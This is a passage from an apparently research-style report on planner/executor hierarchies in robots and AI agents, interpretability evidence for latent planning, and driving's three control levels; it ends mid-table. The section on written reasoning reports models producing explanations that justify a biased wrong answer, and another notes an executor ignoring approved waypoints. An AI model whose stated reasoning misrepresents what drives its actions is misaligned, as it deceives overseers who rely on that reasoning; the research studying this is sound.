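Suppose someone asks a robot for the red cup, then says, "No, the blue one," while the robot is reaching for it. A separate monitor detects the interruption and alerts System 2, which cancels the grasp, waits for confirmation that the arm has stopped, and makes a new plan. System 0 keeps the body stable throughout. If the grasping skill then reports success but the camera shows the blue cup still on the shelf, System 2 has to detect the failure and try again. The monitor can also stop the robot in an emergency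 without waiting for System 2.

One model can fill several of these roles, and several modules can share a single role. System 2 can also bypass System 1, either by sending movement targets straight to System 0 or by writing a program that does System 1's job, as Qwen-UI-Agent did in the dinosaur game. A robot may use all of these routes in a single task.

A planner sometimes does better when it bypasses System 1. In one experiment that Grid Robotics cites, planners could act only through a middle layer of ready-made skills. This restriction raised the success rate of the weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 11% to 63%, but lowered that of the stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, from 92% to 61%. Letting the models decide when to use a skill recovered most of Astra's loss.

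The systems' speeds overlap, so speed alone does not separate them. System 0 typically updates 50 to 1,000 times a second, and Helix's System 1 updates 200 times a second. Helix's System 2 updates 7 to 9 times a second, which is faster than Dyna-2, a robot model that counts as System 1 but updates only about 5 times a second.

Grid Robotics instead counts a component as System 2 only if it decides how to proceed and judges from evidence whether a step has worked. An outsider must be able to identify both kinds of decision, either from the component's output or by replacing the component in a controlled experiment. π0.5 meets part of this test because it writes down its subtask. The upper parts of Helix and GR00T N1 do not qualify on present evidence, because nobody can read a decision in a latent vector and no replacement experiment has revealed one. The framework uses a separate ladder for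 how much work people can hand over to a robot.

### The plan that the executor ignored

A readable plan doesn't prove there is a hierarchy either, because the executor may not use it. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of π0.5 adapted to plan in waypoints. Because that version differs from the original, the results don't show that the original π0.5 ignores its own subtasks.

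Each waypoint contains a target position, a command to open or close the gripper, and the number of small steps to take to get there. The executor turns one waypoint at a time into actions. It also has access to the camera images and the instruction.

The planner was too slow because it produced only one number per pass through the model. Each waypoint in the simulator had eight numbers, so planning seven waypoints took 57 passes, including one to read the images and instruction. A real robot with two arms has more joints, so a plan could take up to 120 passes, and planning took 1,094 milliseconds on average. Each request produced only about half a second of movement, so the arms were idle 71% of the time.

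Xie and colleagues changed the planner to produce a whole waypoint in each pass. This cut the maximum to eight passes and planning time on the real robot to 125 milliseconds. The arms then moved 66% of the time instead of 29%. Average success in the simulator fell from 96.7% to 95.9%.

To test whether the plan mattered, the researchers replaced every target position with the arm's current position and left the gripper commands and durations unchanged. The first test used the faster planner with the original executor. The executor starts from random noise and refines it into actions, so its movements vary a little even when nothing else changes. Replacing the target positions changed the actions 0.6% as much as drawing new random noise did. Changing the main camera image changed them 281% as much as new noise, and changing the instruction changed them 158% as much. Over 500 simulated runs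 of long tasks, replacing every target position did not reduce success.

The executor could work out where to go from the images and instruction, and its training didn't require it to use the target as well. The researchers tried to fix this by feeding the target into every layer of the executor, but success fell to 15%. The distance to the target is almost the sum of the movements the executor is learning to produce, so the executor could learn to derive its movements from that distance without using the images.

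Their final version uses the target in every layer, but only in the early, rough stage of choosing actions. During training, the researchers added random errors to the target and removed it 15% of the time, so the executor still had to use what it saw. The table compares the three versions.

| Executor | Effect of erasing the target on actions, relative to random noise | Response to a changed image, relative to the original | Success with the plan intact | Success lost by erasing the targets |
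|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the fast planner | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0 points |
| Target in every layer, with the slow planner | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 points |
| Target in every layer, with limits, and the fast planner | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

The plan therefore had more influence in the final version, but the executor could often succeed without it, still completing about 89% of the tasks with every target erased. A person who approved the original robot's waypoints would have had almost no control over where the arm went, and would have only partial control with the final version.

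The researchers ran the erasure test only in simulation and trained each version only once. On the real robot, the original system succeeded in 48 of 60 trials, the faster planner in 46 and the final version in 51. These differences are too small to rank the three. The erasure result is a warning about a type of design, and the same test would be worth running on commercial robots.

### What makes a robot hierarchy work

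*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of designs in which a planner passes down subtasks in words, shows how much a good planner can add. It treats each subtask as an option, as Sutton and colleagues define the term, with the VLA as the option's policy.

They compared a VLA alone with two hierarchies that used the same VLA. The simple hierarchy had a planner that did not reason before answering, kept no memory and chose a new subtask at fixed intervals. The best hierarchy had a reasoning planner, lessons from earlier attempts, a written description of the scene and a success detector, which judged when each subtask was complete. The first three columns give success rates in simulation.

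| Design | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect instructions | Fruits that a real robot put on the right plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Simple hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

The planner translates an indirect instruction such as "put the sourest fruit in the bowl" into a command about a lime. In simulation, the best hierarchy had an unfair advantage because it received data from the simulator about which objects were touching. The real robot did not have this data and still did much better than the VLA alone, although the test used only 15 fruits.

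The hierarchy produced this gain by dividing long tasks into familiar pieces and putting indirect instructions into plain words. Speed had little to do with it, since the scenes stayed still unless the robot moved something, and the study assumed that delays did not matter.

The choice of executor made a large difference. On long tasks, a small VLA's success rate was 41.3%, but only 7.5% after extra training on demonstrations from the same simulator, probably because it had become worse at following rephrased commands. Larger planners did no better than small ones once all of them reasoned before answering.

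The success rate on long tasks also depended on when the planner regained control. It was 57.4% with a success detector, 52.4% when the planner took over every eight seconds, and 43.5% when the planner had to predict how long each subtask would take. False reports of success were especially harmful because the planner moved on before the robot had finished.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the hierarchy would still be needed if VLAs became much more reliable. They replaced the VLA with a scripted controller that carried out short commands almost perfectly, but did nothing if it could not recognise the right verbs and nouns. With the full hierarchy, the robot completed about 95% of a set of difficult long tasks. Removing parts of the hierarchy, such as the planner's memory or its description of the scene, could reduce success to nearly zero.

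Good execution of short commands therefore does not replace good planning. The script probably accounts for part of the drop, though, because a learned VLA would at least attempt an unfamiliar command. The researchers acknowledge that a VLA able to complete whole tasks by itself would make a planner almost unnecessary.

### When a subtask in words is too vague

A planner can also make the right decision but have no way to express it. In one test in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to put a hammer on a towel but kept reaching for a toy vegetable. A planner that could give only subtasks would recognise the mistake, repeat "reach for the hammer" and get the same result.

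The researchers trained a VLA to understand more kinds of commands, including movements ("move left"), points on the camera image, and paths for the gripper to follow. The planner could then tell the arm to move right and up to the hammer's handle. To get enough examples, they used other AI models to relabel existing recordings, which turned 38,000 task descriptions into nearly two million commands.

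A person then took the planner's place and had to wait at least two seconds between commands, which ruled out steering the arm directly. With every kind of command available, the robot completed nearly 100% of the tasks. Each kind of command used alone did better than stating the task, but none was best for everything. Pointing worked best for unfamiliar objects, because the robot did not need to know their names, while movement commands worked best for instructions about position.

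A Gemini 3.0 planner also did better with the full range of commands than with subtasks alone. It varied the detail of its commands as it worked. For example, it guided the arm to a banana in a cluttered scene by pointing, then gave only the command to grasp it.

Chen and colleagues show that a subtask described in words can be too weak a command, even when the planner understands the problem. Their solution also lets the planner vary how much discretion the executor has from one command to the next.

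### When two speeds make two levels

A robot with a slow and a fast system has a control hierarchy if the slow system makes choices that outlast the fast system's individual actions, the fast system behaves differently when those choices change, and the slow system can observe the results and choose again. These conditions apply the definition of a level of control to two connected systems. The nodes of 4D/RCS were designed to meet all three.

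The robots in Hu and colleagues' study also meet the conditions for levels of control. Their planner chooses subtasks that last several seconds, the choice strongly affects success, and the planner sees the scene again before choosing the next one. τ0-VLA qualifies too. π0.5 can qualify even though it is a single model, as long as its actions depend on the subtask it has written.

Xie and colleagues' original robot had a separate planner, a readable plan and two speeds, but it was not a real hierarchy for target positions. The limited version is a real hierarchy, although a loose one. UniFS and most of Leap-VLA fail to be hierarchies for a different reason: their slow parts supply information without choosing anything. The exception in Leap-VLA is a check that stops the robot when the instruction does not fit the scene, which is a higher-level decision because it determines whether to act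 at all. Yang and colleagues added the check because the robot tended to keep handling objects in such cases.

Helix is harder to classify. Its fast part receives the instruction only through the latent vector, so it needs the vector to follow different instructions. But the vector might be only the instruction translated into numbers. Figure also trained the fast part to estimate how much of the task is complete, a judgement that a planner would normally make. The case for a separate level is stronger for the whole-body controller in Helix 02, because it corrects the robot's balance within milliseconds, while the parts above it determine where to go and what to pick up.

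A version of the erasure test could help settle the question for Helix. A researcher could record the vector late in a task, when the robot is closing a drawer, and insert it at the start, when the drawer is empty. If the robot tried to close the empty drawer, the vector would contain a decision about what to do next. If it filled the drawer as usual, the fast part would be keeping track of the task by itself.

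## Do agents trained end to end contain separate planning and execution?

An end-to-end agent has no planner module, but it may still have learned to plan. Many different hierarchies can produce the same behaviour, so researchers have to look inside the model for evidence of a hierarchy. They have found information about later steps in many models, and in some of these, changing that information also changed the behaviour. They have not found a distinct part that makes plans for another part to carry out.

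### Three claims of increasing strength

Suppose a single model is working on the expense claim and has just found that the hotel's email has no attachment. The statement "it plans to try the website next" could mean three things.

In the weakest sense, an agent contains separate planning and execution if an observer could decode its next step from the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes its input. In a stronger sense, this information also causes the later behaviour, so replacing it with "phone the hotel" would make the agent look for a phone number. In the strongest sense, one part of the model chooses the step and other parts carry it out. A researcher could then damage the part that chooses without affecting the agent's ability to click, or the reverse.

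### How to look for a plan inside a model

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes it through dozens of layers. Each layer takes the list as input and adds its output to those numbers. Researchers usually examine the running total, called the residual stream.

A probe is a small model that predicts something from these numbers. If **h** is the residual stream at one position and layer, a linear probe calculates

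softmax(*W***h** + **b**),

which gives a probability for each possible answer, such as each subgoal. Researchers fit *W* and **b** on some recorded runs and test the probe on others. If it does better than a probe fitted to shuffled answers, the activations contain information about the answer.

If a probe can predict a model's later output, that does not show that the model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the model needs no plan to produce it.

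A powerful probe can work out a plan itself, which the researcher would then wrongly attribute to the agent. For example, if the activations contain only a map of a maze, a large network might use the map to find the route. A linear probe is less likely to do this because it can do little more than weight the activations and add them up. However, simple probes can miss information that the model stores in a complicated form.

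Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect a model's output. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes to match the run they came from. Steering instead adds a vector to the activations, often a scaled difference between the average activations on two kinds of input.

Hanna and Ameisen found that a probe can detect information that has little influence on a model's choice. They asked models to continue a story by introducing a new animal. For some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. But when the researchers replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that led to a different animal, that other animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases.

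Patching and steering show what happens when a researcher inserts information into a model, but the model may not normally work that way. Neither method can establish on its own that a model has a separate planner, because a change in one place may affect behavior through the whole network.

### Subgoals in games and small worlds

Some of the earlier evidence comes from two 2024 studies of game-playing systems, cited in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026). Jenner and colleagues found that a chess-playing network represents optimal future moves. Taufeeque and colleagues found that an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, encodes its planned actions up to about 50 steps ahead.

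A grading checklist in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists further signs of planning in game-playing agents of this kind. The plan should improve as the network computes for longer, change when a route is blocked, and grow both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These are signs that the network is working out a plan, not just storing one.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) looked for subgoals in models trained only to predict what happens next. The models learned from recordings of observations and actions, without rewards or subgoal labels. In the recordings, agents visited coloured locations in a set order, either moving through a grid world or controlling the joints of a simulated four-legged robot.

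In the grid world, a linear probe on the model's activations could still decode which subgoal the recorded agent was pursuing, and its predictions became more accurate as the agent got further. The model predicted one action at a time, but it had learned to infer a goal that lasted for many actions.

The researchers then tried to control the subgoal. They changed the residual stream **e** in the middle of the network to

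**e** + *U***e**,

where *U* is a matrix trained for one subgoal. By switching between these matrices in the right order, they got the model to complete tasks that were longer than its training tasks and combined subgoals in new orders. The model's own weights stayed the same.

Probes could read the subgoal in layers from the middle of the network to the end, but the matrices worked best near the middle. This suggests that the later layers gradually turn a subgoal into individual movements. The researchers had trained each matrix to produce the behaviour they wanted, so the experiment shows that a simple change can set the subgoal, but not that the unmodified model sets it the same way.

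Kobayashi and colleagues added a second network, the metacontroller, to avoid needing subgoal labels. It reads the residual stream, produces a matrix, and keeps using that matrix until a learned switch replaces it. During training it has access to the whole recording, including what happens later. In the robot task, the switch learned to replace the matrix almost exactly when the recorded agent changed subgoals.

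The combined system could also learn new tasks by trying sequences of subgoals. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on these tasks because the model had only about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a task by varying individual actions.

A matrix and the switch work much like an option's policy and stopping condition. The study found subgoals inside the original model, but the researchers added the metacontroller, the network that acts as the planner by choosing among them. When they trained both networks together from the start, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the beginning.

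### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose language model. The model received a text drawing of a grid of up to 15 by 15 cells and had to reach a goal cell one move at a time. The researchers recorded the model's activations just before it began its written reasoning and just after it finished.

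The earlier activations contained a rough map of the grid. A small neural network could identify about 70% of the cells from them, while a linear probe did much worse. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map, so many of the agent's errors may have come from a poor map rather than poor planning.

Since the activations contained a map, a decoder could have worked out the route itself. Arghal and colleagues took two precautions against this when they trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves. It had to predict all ten at once, so it could not base each prediction on the previous one. They also compared decoders of different sizes, expecting larger ones to do better if the decoder was solving the maze. The two-layer decoder did best overall, ahead of the four-layer one. This is some evidence that the decoder was not solving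 the maze, but it is not conclusive, because the largest decoder may have overfitted its 3,000 training routes.

The two-layer decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from the activations before reasoning and 66.5% from those after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. The earlier activations worked better for predicting sequences of five or more moves. Using them, the decoder got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because routes through a grid often repeat the same move.

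The causal evidence was weaker. In preliminary patching experiments, the researchers copied in activations from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they patched every layer at once, at either the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the action. Patching a single layer at the kind of position where the decoder had worked was ineffective.

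### Planning a rhyme

Rhymes are a convenient test of planning because a poet may need to choose the last word of a line before writing the rest. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic, which developed the model, had guessed that it wrote such lines word by word without much forethought.

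The researchers found that features for "rabbit" (patterns of activity that represent the word) were active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed these features, the model was much more likely to end the line with another rhyme, such as "habit". The earlier words in the line also changed, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

This example includes both forward and backward planning, and Hanna and Ameisen require both before they call something planning. In forward planning, early information causes a later word. In backward planning, the same information also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to that word.

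Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the plan?*, 2026) looked for the same effects in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They added a steering vector at a single position near the end of the first line. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed, and also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. They concluded that implicit planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

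That conclusion depends on where the steering took place. In most of these models, steering worked at the last word of the first line, which determines the rhyme. Changing the activations there is close to changing the word in the prompt, so the model may simply attend back to that word when it needs a rhyme. The line break after the word is a better place to look for a plan, because a line break has no sound.

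*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the two positions in 14 open models. In the largest model of each of three families, probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break. Patching gave very different results. The table shows how often the model switched to the new rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at one position.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
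|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the ten models left out of the table exceeded 7% at the line break. Information about the rhyme was therefore common at that point, but only Gemma-3-27B clearly used it.

In that model, influence over the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads, which move information between positions. When they changed only what these heads carried from the last word, the model produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole residual stream at the best layer. These heads are the most clearly separate part found in any of the language-model studies, but they carry the rhyme rather than choose the word. The patching results also come from only five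 pairs of prompts.

Hanna and Ameisen studied an even shorter plan. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest consistently wrote "an" when it should, and features for "accountant" were already active when it did. Suppressing such features made "an" less likely and strengthening them made it more likely, even in medium-sized models that often chose the wrong article.

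When the same models wrote couplets, changing the larger models' rhyme features often changed the final word. The words in between also changed, but they did not lead to the new rhyme any better than the original words had. The models planned forwards but showed little sign of planning backwards.

### From paragraphs to code

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode whole paragraphs from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's activations at the blank line before a new paragraph. One method inserted the activations into a copy of the model with an empty prompt and let it generate text. The other used a linear map to convert them into a code that a separate model could turn into text.

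The researchers scored the results by their similarity to the paragraph the model had actually written. An empty prompt scored 0.20 and a fresh attempt with the full context scored 0.82. The two methods scored 0.43 and 0.55, close to the 0.50 from showing the model the paragraph's first five tokens.

The second method found at least the right general area in 76% of cases but recovered few details. Outlines of whole documents were even harder to recover. In another model, Gemma 2 9B, the next paragraph's topic was barely detectable before the blank line. Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as decodability, so their main results bear only on the weakest of the three claims.

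Coding is the closest match to long computer tasks. Silva and colleagues recorded 22,714 attempts by two coding agents to fix real software, with a median length of 52 steps. They trained linear probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests a given number of steps later. They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

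For one agent, probes predicted the current program with an AUC of about 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.82 on another. For the program 25 steps later, the AUC was about 0.55 and 0.65. Silva and colleagues use the term "latent programming horizon" for how far ahead the probes can predict. They note that the probes do not show that the agent uses the information they detect.

The probes also predict whether the program will work, not what the agent will change, so they may partly measure how hard the task is. Suppose an agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that scores each attempt only by its task's success rate gets an AUC of 0.9 across all the attempts.

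*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) controlled for difficulty by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. The recordings came from Silva and colleagues' collection, in which each agent attempted each of 500 tasks ten times. Probes on activations from the first ten turns had an average AUC of only 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

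The later result does not refute the earlier one, because the two studies predicted different things. Silva and colleagues predicted the program's state at set distances throughout a run, while Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the final result from the start of the run. The later study could also have missed a weak signal. Still, it leaves open how much of the programming horizon reflects a plan rather than the difficulty of the task.

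### Does written reasoning govern the action?

Many end-to-end agents now write out their reasoning before they act. This text could serve as a plan, but only if it influences the action.

In the maze experiment, GPT-OSS-20B gave its chosen move a probability close to 1 once it had finished reasoning. The decoder recovered the move only 66.5% of the time, which shows that a probe can miss information that is almost certainly there. The model's near-certainty could mean that the reasoning determined the move, or that the model selected the move earlier and generated reasoning to match.

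Maar and colleagues cite evidence that the second can happen. In studies from 2023 and 2025, researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote explanations justifying that answer before stating it, so the answer was already influencing the explanation.

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) cites newer work with mixed results on whether reasoning shapes a model's answer. Boppana and colleagues decoded a model's final answer well before it appeared in the reasoning. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that models refine concepts as they reason, and steering experiments showed that this refinement affects accuracy. Models may therefore do some of their reasoning after they have decided, although some of it contributes to the decision.

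A tester could find out which applies by editing the reasoning, as they would a separate plan. If the agent writes "the minibar is a private expense, so I will leave it out", the tester could change this to "the company pays for the minibar" and see whether the agent then includes the charge.

The result may differ between agents and between decisions, just as executors given separate plans sometimes followed them and sometimes ignored them. Written reasoning is still the most promising place to look for a planning stage in an end-to-end agent, because a tester can edit it directly.

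### Is any of this a level of control?

A level of control needs its own scope, time horizon and feedback loop. A planned rhyme has a scope and a short horizon, but the model gets no feedback from an environment while it writes the line. The results on paragraphs and code show that the model has information about what comes later, but they don't identify a decision that this information controls.

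The subgoals that Kobayashi and colleagues found come closest to separate planning and execution. Each lasts for many actions, and changing it sends the simulated robot somewhere else without disrupting its walking. This is good evidence that one network can represent behaviour on two time scales. It is weaker evidence of two control loops, because either the researchers or the added metacontroller decided when to change the subgoal. The experiments did not show whether the original model would abandon a subgoal that had become impossible.

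These experiments also differed greatly from most computer work, and none examined an agent that works through a screen. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the language models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and none was among the strongest of 2026. The rhymes required looking about eight tokens ahead. The model could see the whole maze, and only its own moves changed it, whereas most of an expenses website is out of view at any moment and a new email can change the task. Arghal and colleagues chose a fully visible maze partly because language-model agents, including frontier models, did poorly when they could see only part of it.

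Agents trained by reinforcement learning may plan more than these text models. Hanna and Ameisen point out that ordinary pretraining supplies the correct next word even after the model has predicted the wrong one, which reduces the pressure to plan. In reinforcement learning, a bad early choice affects everything that follows, so planning ahead is more useful.

Stronger evidence would come from an experiment on a complete task such as the expense claim. Researchers would look for activations that represent which expenses to include and that persist while the agent fills in the form. If planning and execution are separate, changing these activations should make the agent leave out the hotel but enter everything else as accurately as before. Damaging a different part of the network should make the agent miss buttons but still choose the same expenses. If the hotel's invoice turned out to be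 missing, the activations that represent the choice of expenses should change.

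## Do these layers match strategic, tactical and operational control?

An agent's layers sometimes match the strategic, tactical and operational levels of driving, mainly in vehicles and robots. In software the match is usually loose. A planner and its executor are two neighbouring levels in a hierarchy that may have many more, so neither always corresponds to the same level of control. The match also depends on the field, because the meanings of the three terms, and even their order, vary between fields.

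### What the words mean in different fields

| Field | Largest decisions | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Strategic: the trip and route | Tactical: manoeuvres in traffic | Operational: corrections to steering and speed |
| Management | Strategic: long-term aims | Tactical: plans that support those aims | Operational: routine procedures |
| US military doctrine | Strategic: national aims | Operational: campaigns | Tactical: battles |

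The idea of three levels of driving predates Michon's 1985 chapter, though Salvucci's *Modeling Driver Behavior* (2006) and the J3016 standard both credit it to that chapter. According to *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (2017), Michon cited a lecture he had given in 1971, and Donges published a similar hierarchy of navigation, guidance and stabilisation in 1982.

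Writers on driving still disagree about which level some decisions belong to. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020), which compares 25 models of how people make decisions at a busy junction, treats a driver's general choice of speed as strategic, while SAE International treats selecting an appropriate speed as tactical. Both can be right, because a driver may have one rule for the whole trip ("never above 100") and still slow down for a particular van. The 2020 paper also uses "strategic" as game theorists do, for decisions that take other people's likely decisions into account. If a driver edges into a junction because she expects the other car to yield, her decision is strategic in that sense but tactical in Michon's.

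Management uses the same order of levels as driving, but does not tie them to vehicles or to timescales in seconds. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) traces its levels to Anthony, who in 1964 distinguished strategic planning, management control and technical control. Later writers recast these as strategic, tactical and operational decisions. In the paper's version, strategic decisions are long-term, abstract and hard to prove wrong at the outset, while operational decisions are mostly procedural and easy to check. The paper also adds a fourth level above these three, "ideals", which covers an organisation's mission, its very long-term vision and its reasons for having its goals.

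In US military doctrine, the operational level connects tactical actions with strategic objectives. The US Army introduced it in the 1982 edition of its field manual FM 100-5. The highest of the eight levels in 4D/RCS, the NIST vehicle architecture, is the battalion, which is a tactical unit. All eight levels would therefore lie at or below the military's tactical level, and a day's movement of 160 vehicles would be in the same category as a lane change.

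The driving sense is the useful one for comparing agents with vehicles, and the three words have that sense from here on.

### Four tests for a level

Having its own scope, time horizon and feedback loop makes a layer of decisions a level of control. To resemble the levels of driving, it also needs the right relationship with its neighbours. Four tests cover both requirements:

1. **The level has its own time horizon.** A route may hold for an hour, a lane change for several seconds and a steering correction for a fraction of a second. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2021) refers to "operational and tactical timescales", which suggests that time is part of what separates the levels.
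2. **The level has its own feedback loop.** It receives the results of its decisions and can change them. A navigation system that recalculates the route after a wrong turn passes this test, and a printed list of directions fails it.
3. **Commands flow down and reports flow up.** *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* describes signals that rise from the sensors through several levels and come back down to the steering and brakes, in the shape of an upside-down U. A command can also be indirect. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a delivery company offers its drivers a bonus for meeting a target instead of directing every turn.
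4. **The level below does not remake the decisions.** It may fill in whatever a decision leaves open, and it may report that the decision cannot work. But if the executor is free to choose a different destination, the choice of destination belongs to the executor.

The table applies the tests to the systems covered so far.

| System | Own time horizon | Own feedback loop | Commands down, reports up | Decisions stand at the level below |
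|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical task network | No, depth does not set duration | No, if planning ends before execution begins | Commands only | Yes |
| Options | For each option, but not for a layer of options | Yes | Yes, control returns when an option stops | Yes |
| 4D/RCS vehicle control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by design |
| Language-model planner and executor | Sometimes | Only if the planner sees results | Usually, though reports can omit something important | Only if software enforces the plan |
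| Planner and grounding model | Not for the grounding model | Not for the grounding model | Commands only, because the planner reads the result from the screen | Usually, unless the description is ambiguous |
| Slow and fast robot systems | Usually | If the slow system checks results | In some designs | In some designs; one robot ignored its planned positions |

Only 4D/RCS passes all four tests without qualification, and it passes as a design rather than as a finished system. By 2002, NIST and its partners had built very little of it above the level of a single vehicle. Among individual robot designs, the best hierarchy in the Google DeepMind study also passes.

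A task network's decisions are binding, but a classical planner receives no feedback on how they turn out. A language model that writes itself a plan does receive every result, though it may abandon the plan without any decision to do so. Adding feedback to the task network, or enforcement to the language model, would bring either system closer to having two real levels of control.

### The case for a match

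The best argument for describing a complex system level by level comes from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagined a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles within each room. Suppose temperature differences between cubicles in the same room halve every hour, while differences between rooms halve every hundred hours. After ten hours, the differences within a room have shrunk to about a thousandth of their original size, but those between rooms are still 93% as large as they were. A single temperature for each room is therefore enough to predict the next few days, and predictions for one room over the next ten minutes can ignore the rest of the building.

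Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Its parts behave almost independently over a short period, and over a long period they affect one another only through totals or averages.

A car journey comes close to this. The route is effectively fixed during a half-second steering correction. Over an hour, a route planner can ignore the thousands of corrections and track only the car's position and speed. An engineer can therefore improve the steering without redesigning the navigation, and researchers can study the levels separately. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* models risk separately at each level because drivers' motives and judgements of risk differ between levels. For example, the same person might choose a cautious route and then overtake recklessly.

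Engineers have used the three levels to design vehicles as well as to describe drivers. *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* develops a technical architecture starting from the tasks of human drivers. The car that won the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government contest for driverless vehicles, had separate layers for planning its mission, choosing its behaviour and planning its motion. These correspond well to strategic, tactical and operational decisions.

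Three levels can also summarise a deeper hierarchy such as 4D/RCS, with little lost for questions about a single trip. Its two lowest levels plan up to half a second ahead and are operational in the driving sense. The next two plan between 5 seconds and a minute ahead and deal with obstacles and short stretches of ground, so they are mostly tactical. The top four plan from ten minutes to a day ahead and are strategic.

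However, the time scales do not require that grouping. From the bottom of 4D/RCS up to the section level, each horizon is 10 to 12 times as long as the one below, whether or not the two levels fall in the same group. Above that, the ratio is about five or six. Simon's argument therefore supports eight levels as well as it supports three. The 2020 paper on hierarchical games defines its model over a numbered set of levels, so its mathematics would also work with more than three.

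The best reason to prefer three levels is that people already know what a trip, a manoeuvre and a steering correction are. That familiarity helps a standard like J3016, which SAE International wants to be useful in law, the media and public discussion as well as in engineering, but it is not evidence that a machine contains three layers.

### The case against a match

Task decomposition has no natural depth, and nothing in a chain of goals and subgoals marks where strategy ends and tactics begin. Chin and colleagues describe a person who wants to be happy, so she wants a holiday, so she needs a destination. To book the flight, she needs websites to search, criteria for choosing and a way to pay. She could break these steps down again into forms, fields and clicks.

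The level of a decision also depends on whose task it belongs to. Chin and colleagues' delivery company sets each driver's route, and the driver decides how to drive it and which parcels to unload at each stop. Choosing a route is the standard example of a strategic decision in driving, but for a company with 500 trucks, one truck's route on one morning is routine. Language-model agents create the same situation whenever they delegate. "Get the hotel invoice" is one step for the agent that handles the expense claim, but the entire goal of the worker that receives it.

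Software tasks also often lack physical constraints on how quickly each kind of decision must be made. Driving has these constraints because the car keeps moving, covering 30 metres on a motorway while its driver thinks for a second. An expenses form usually stays the same however long the agent spends on a click. A Friday deadline limits the time for the whole claim but doesn't set separate time scales for the decisions within it.

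One remedy is to measure horizons in actions instead of seconds, as in the options framework. Deciding which payments to claim might then govern 200 actions, while entering the hotel expense might govern 20 and choosing a button might govern one. This preserves the order of the decisions, but the counts depend on the agent's tools. If the agent writes a script that fills in the whole form, it replaces the 200 actions with a single action.

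Web tasks may not be nearly decomposable either. Plan-and-Act did better when its trained planner revised the plan after every action than when it planned once. Some of that gain may come from more specific instructions. But if a plan has to change after every click, the planner and the executor work on the same time scale, and neither can be understood well without the other.

Planning can also occur at every level, as in 4D/RCS, where one node's executor sends commands to the next node's planner. "Planner" and "executor" therefore describe the two sides of a handover, and a deep hierarchy has many handovers. A planner may choose a destination or the next movement of a wheel, so the division between planner and executor does not match the division between strategic and operational control.

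### The expense claim at three depths

Suppose three developers each build a system to handle the same expense claim. The systems' longest chains of delegation have two, three and five agents. The table shows which agent makes each decision.

| Decision | Two agents | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which payments to claim, and when to submit | Planner | Lead agent | Lead agent |
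| How to divide and order the work | Planner | Worker | Trip agent |
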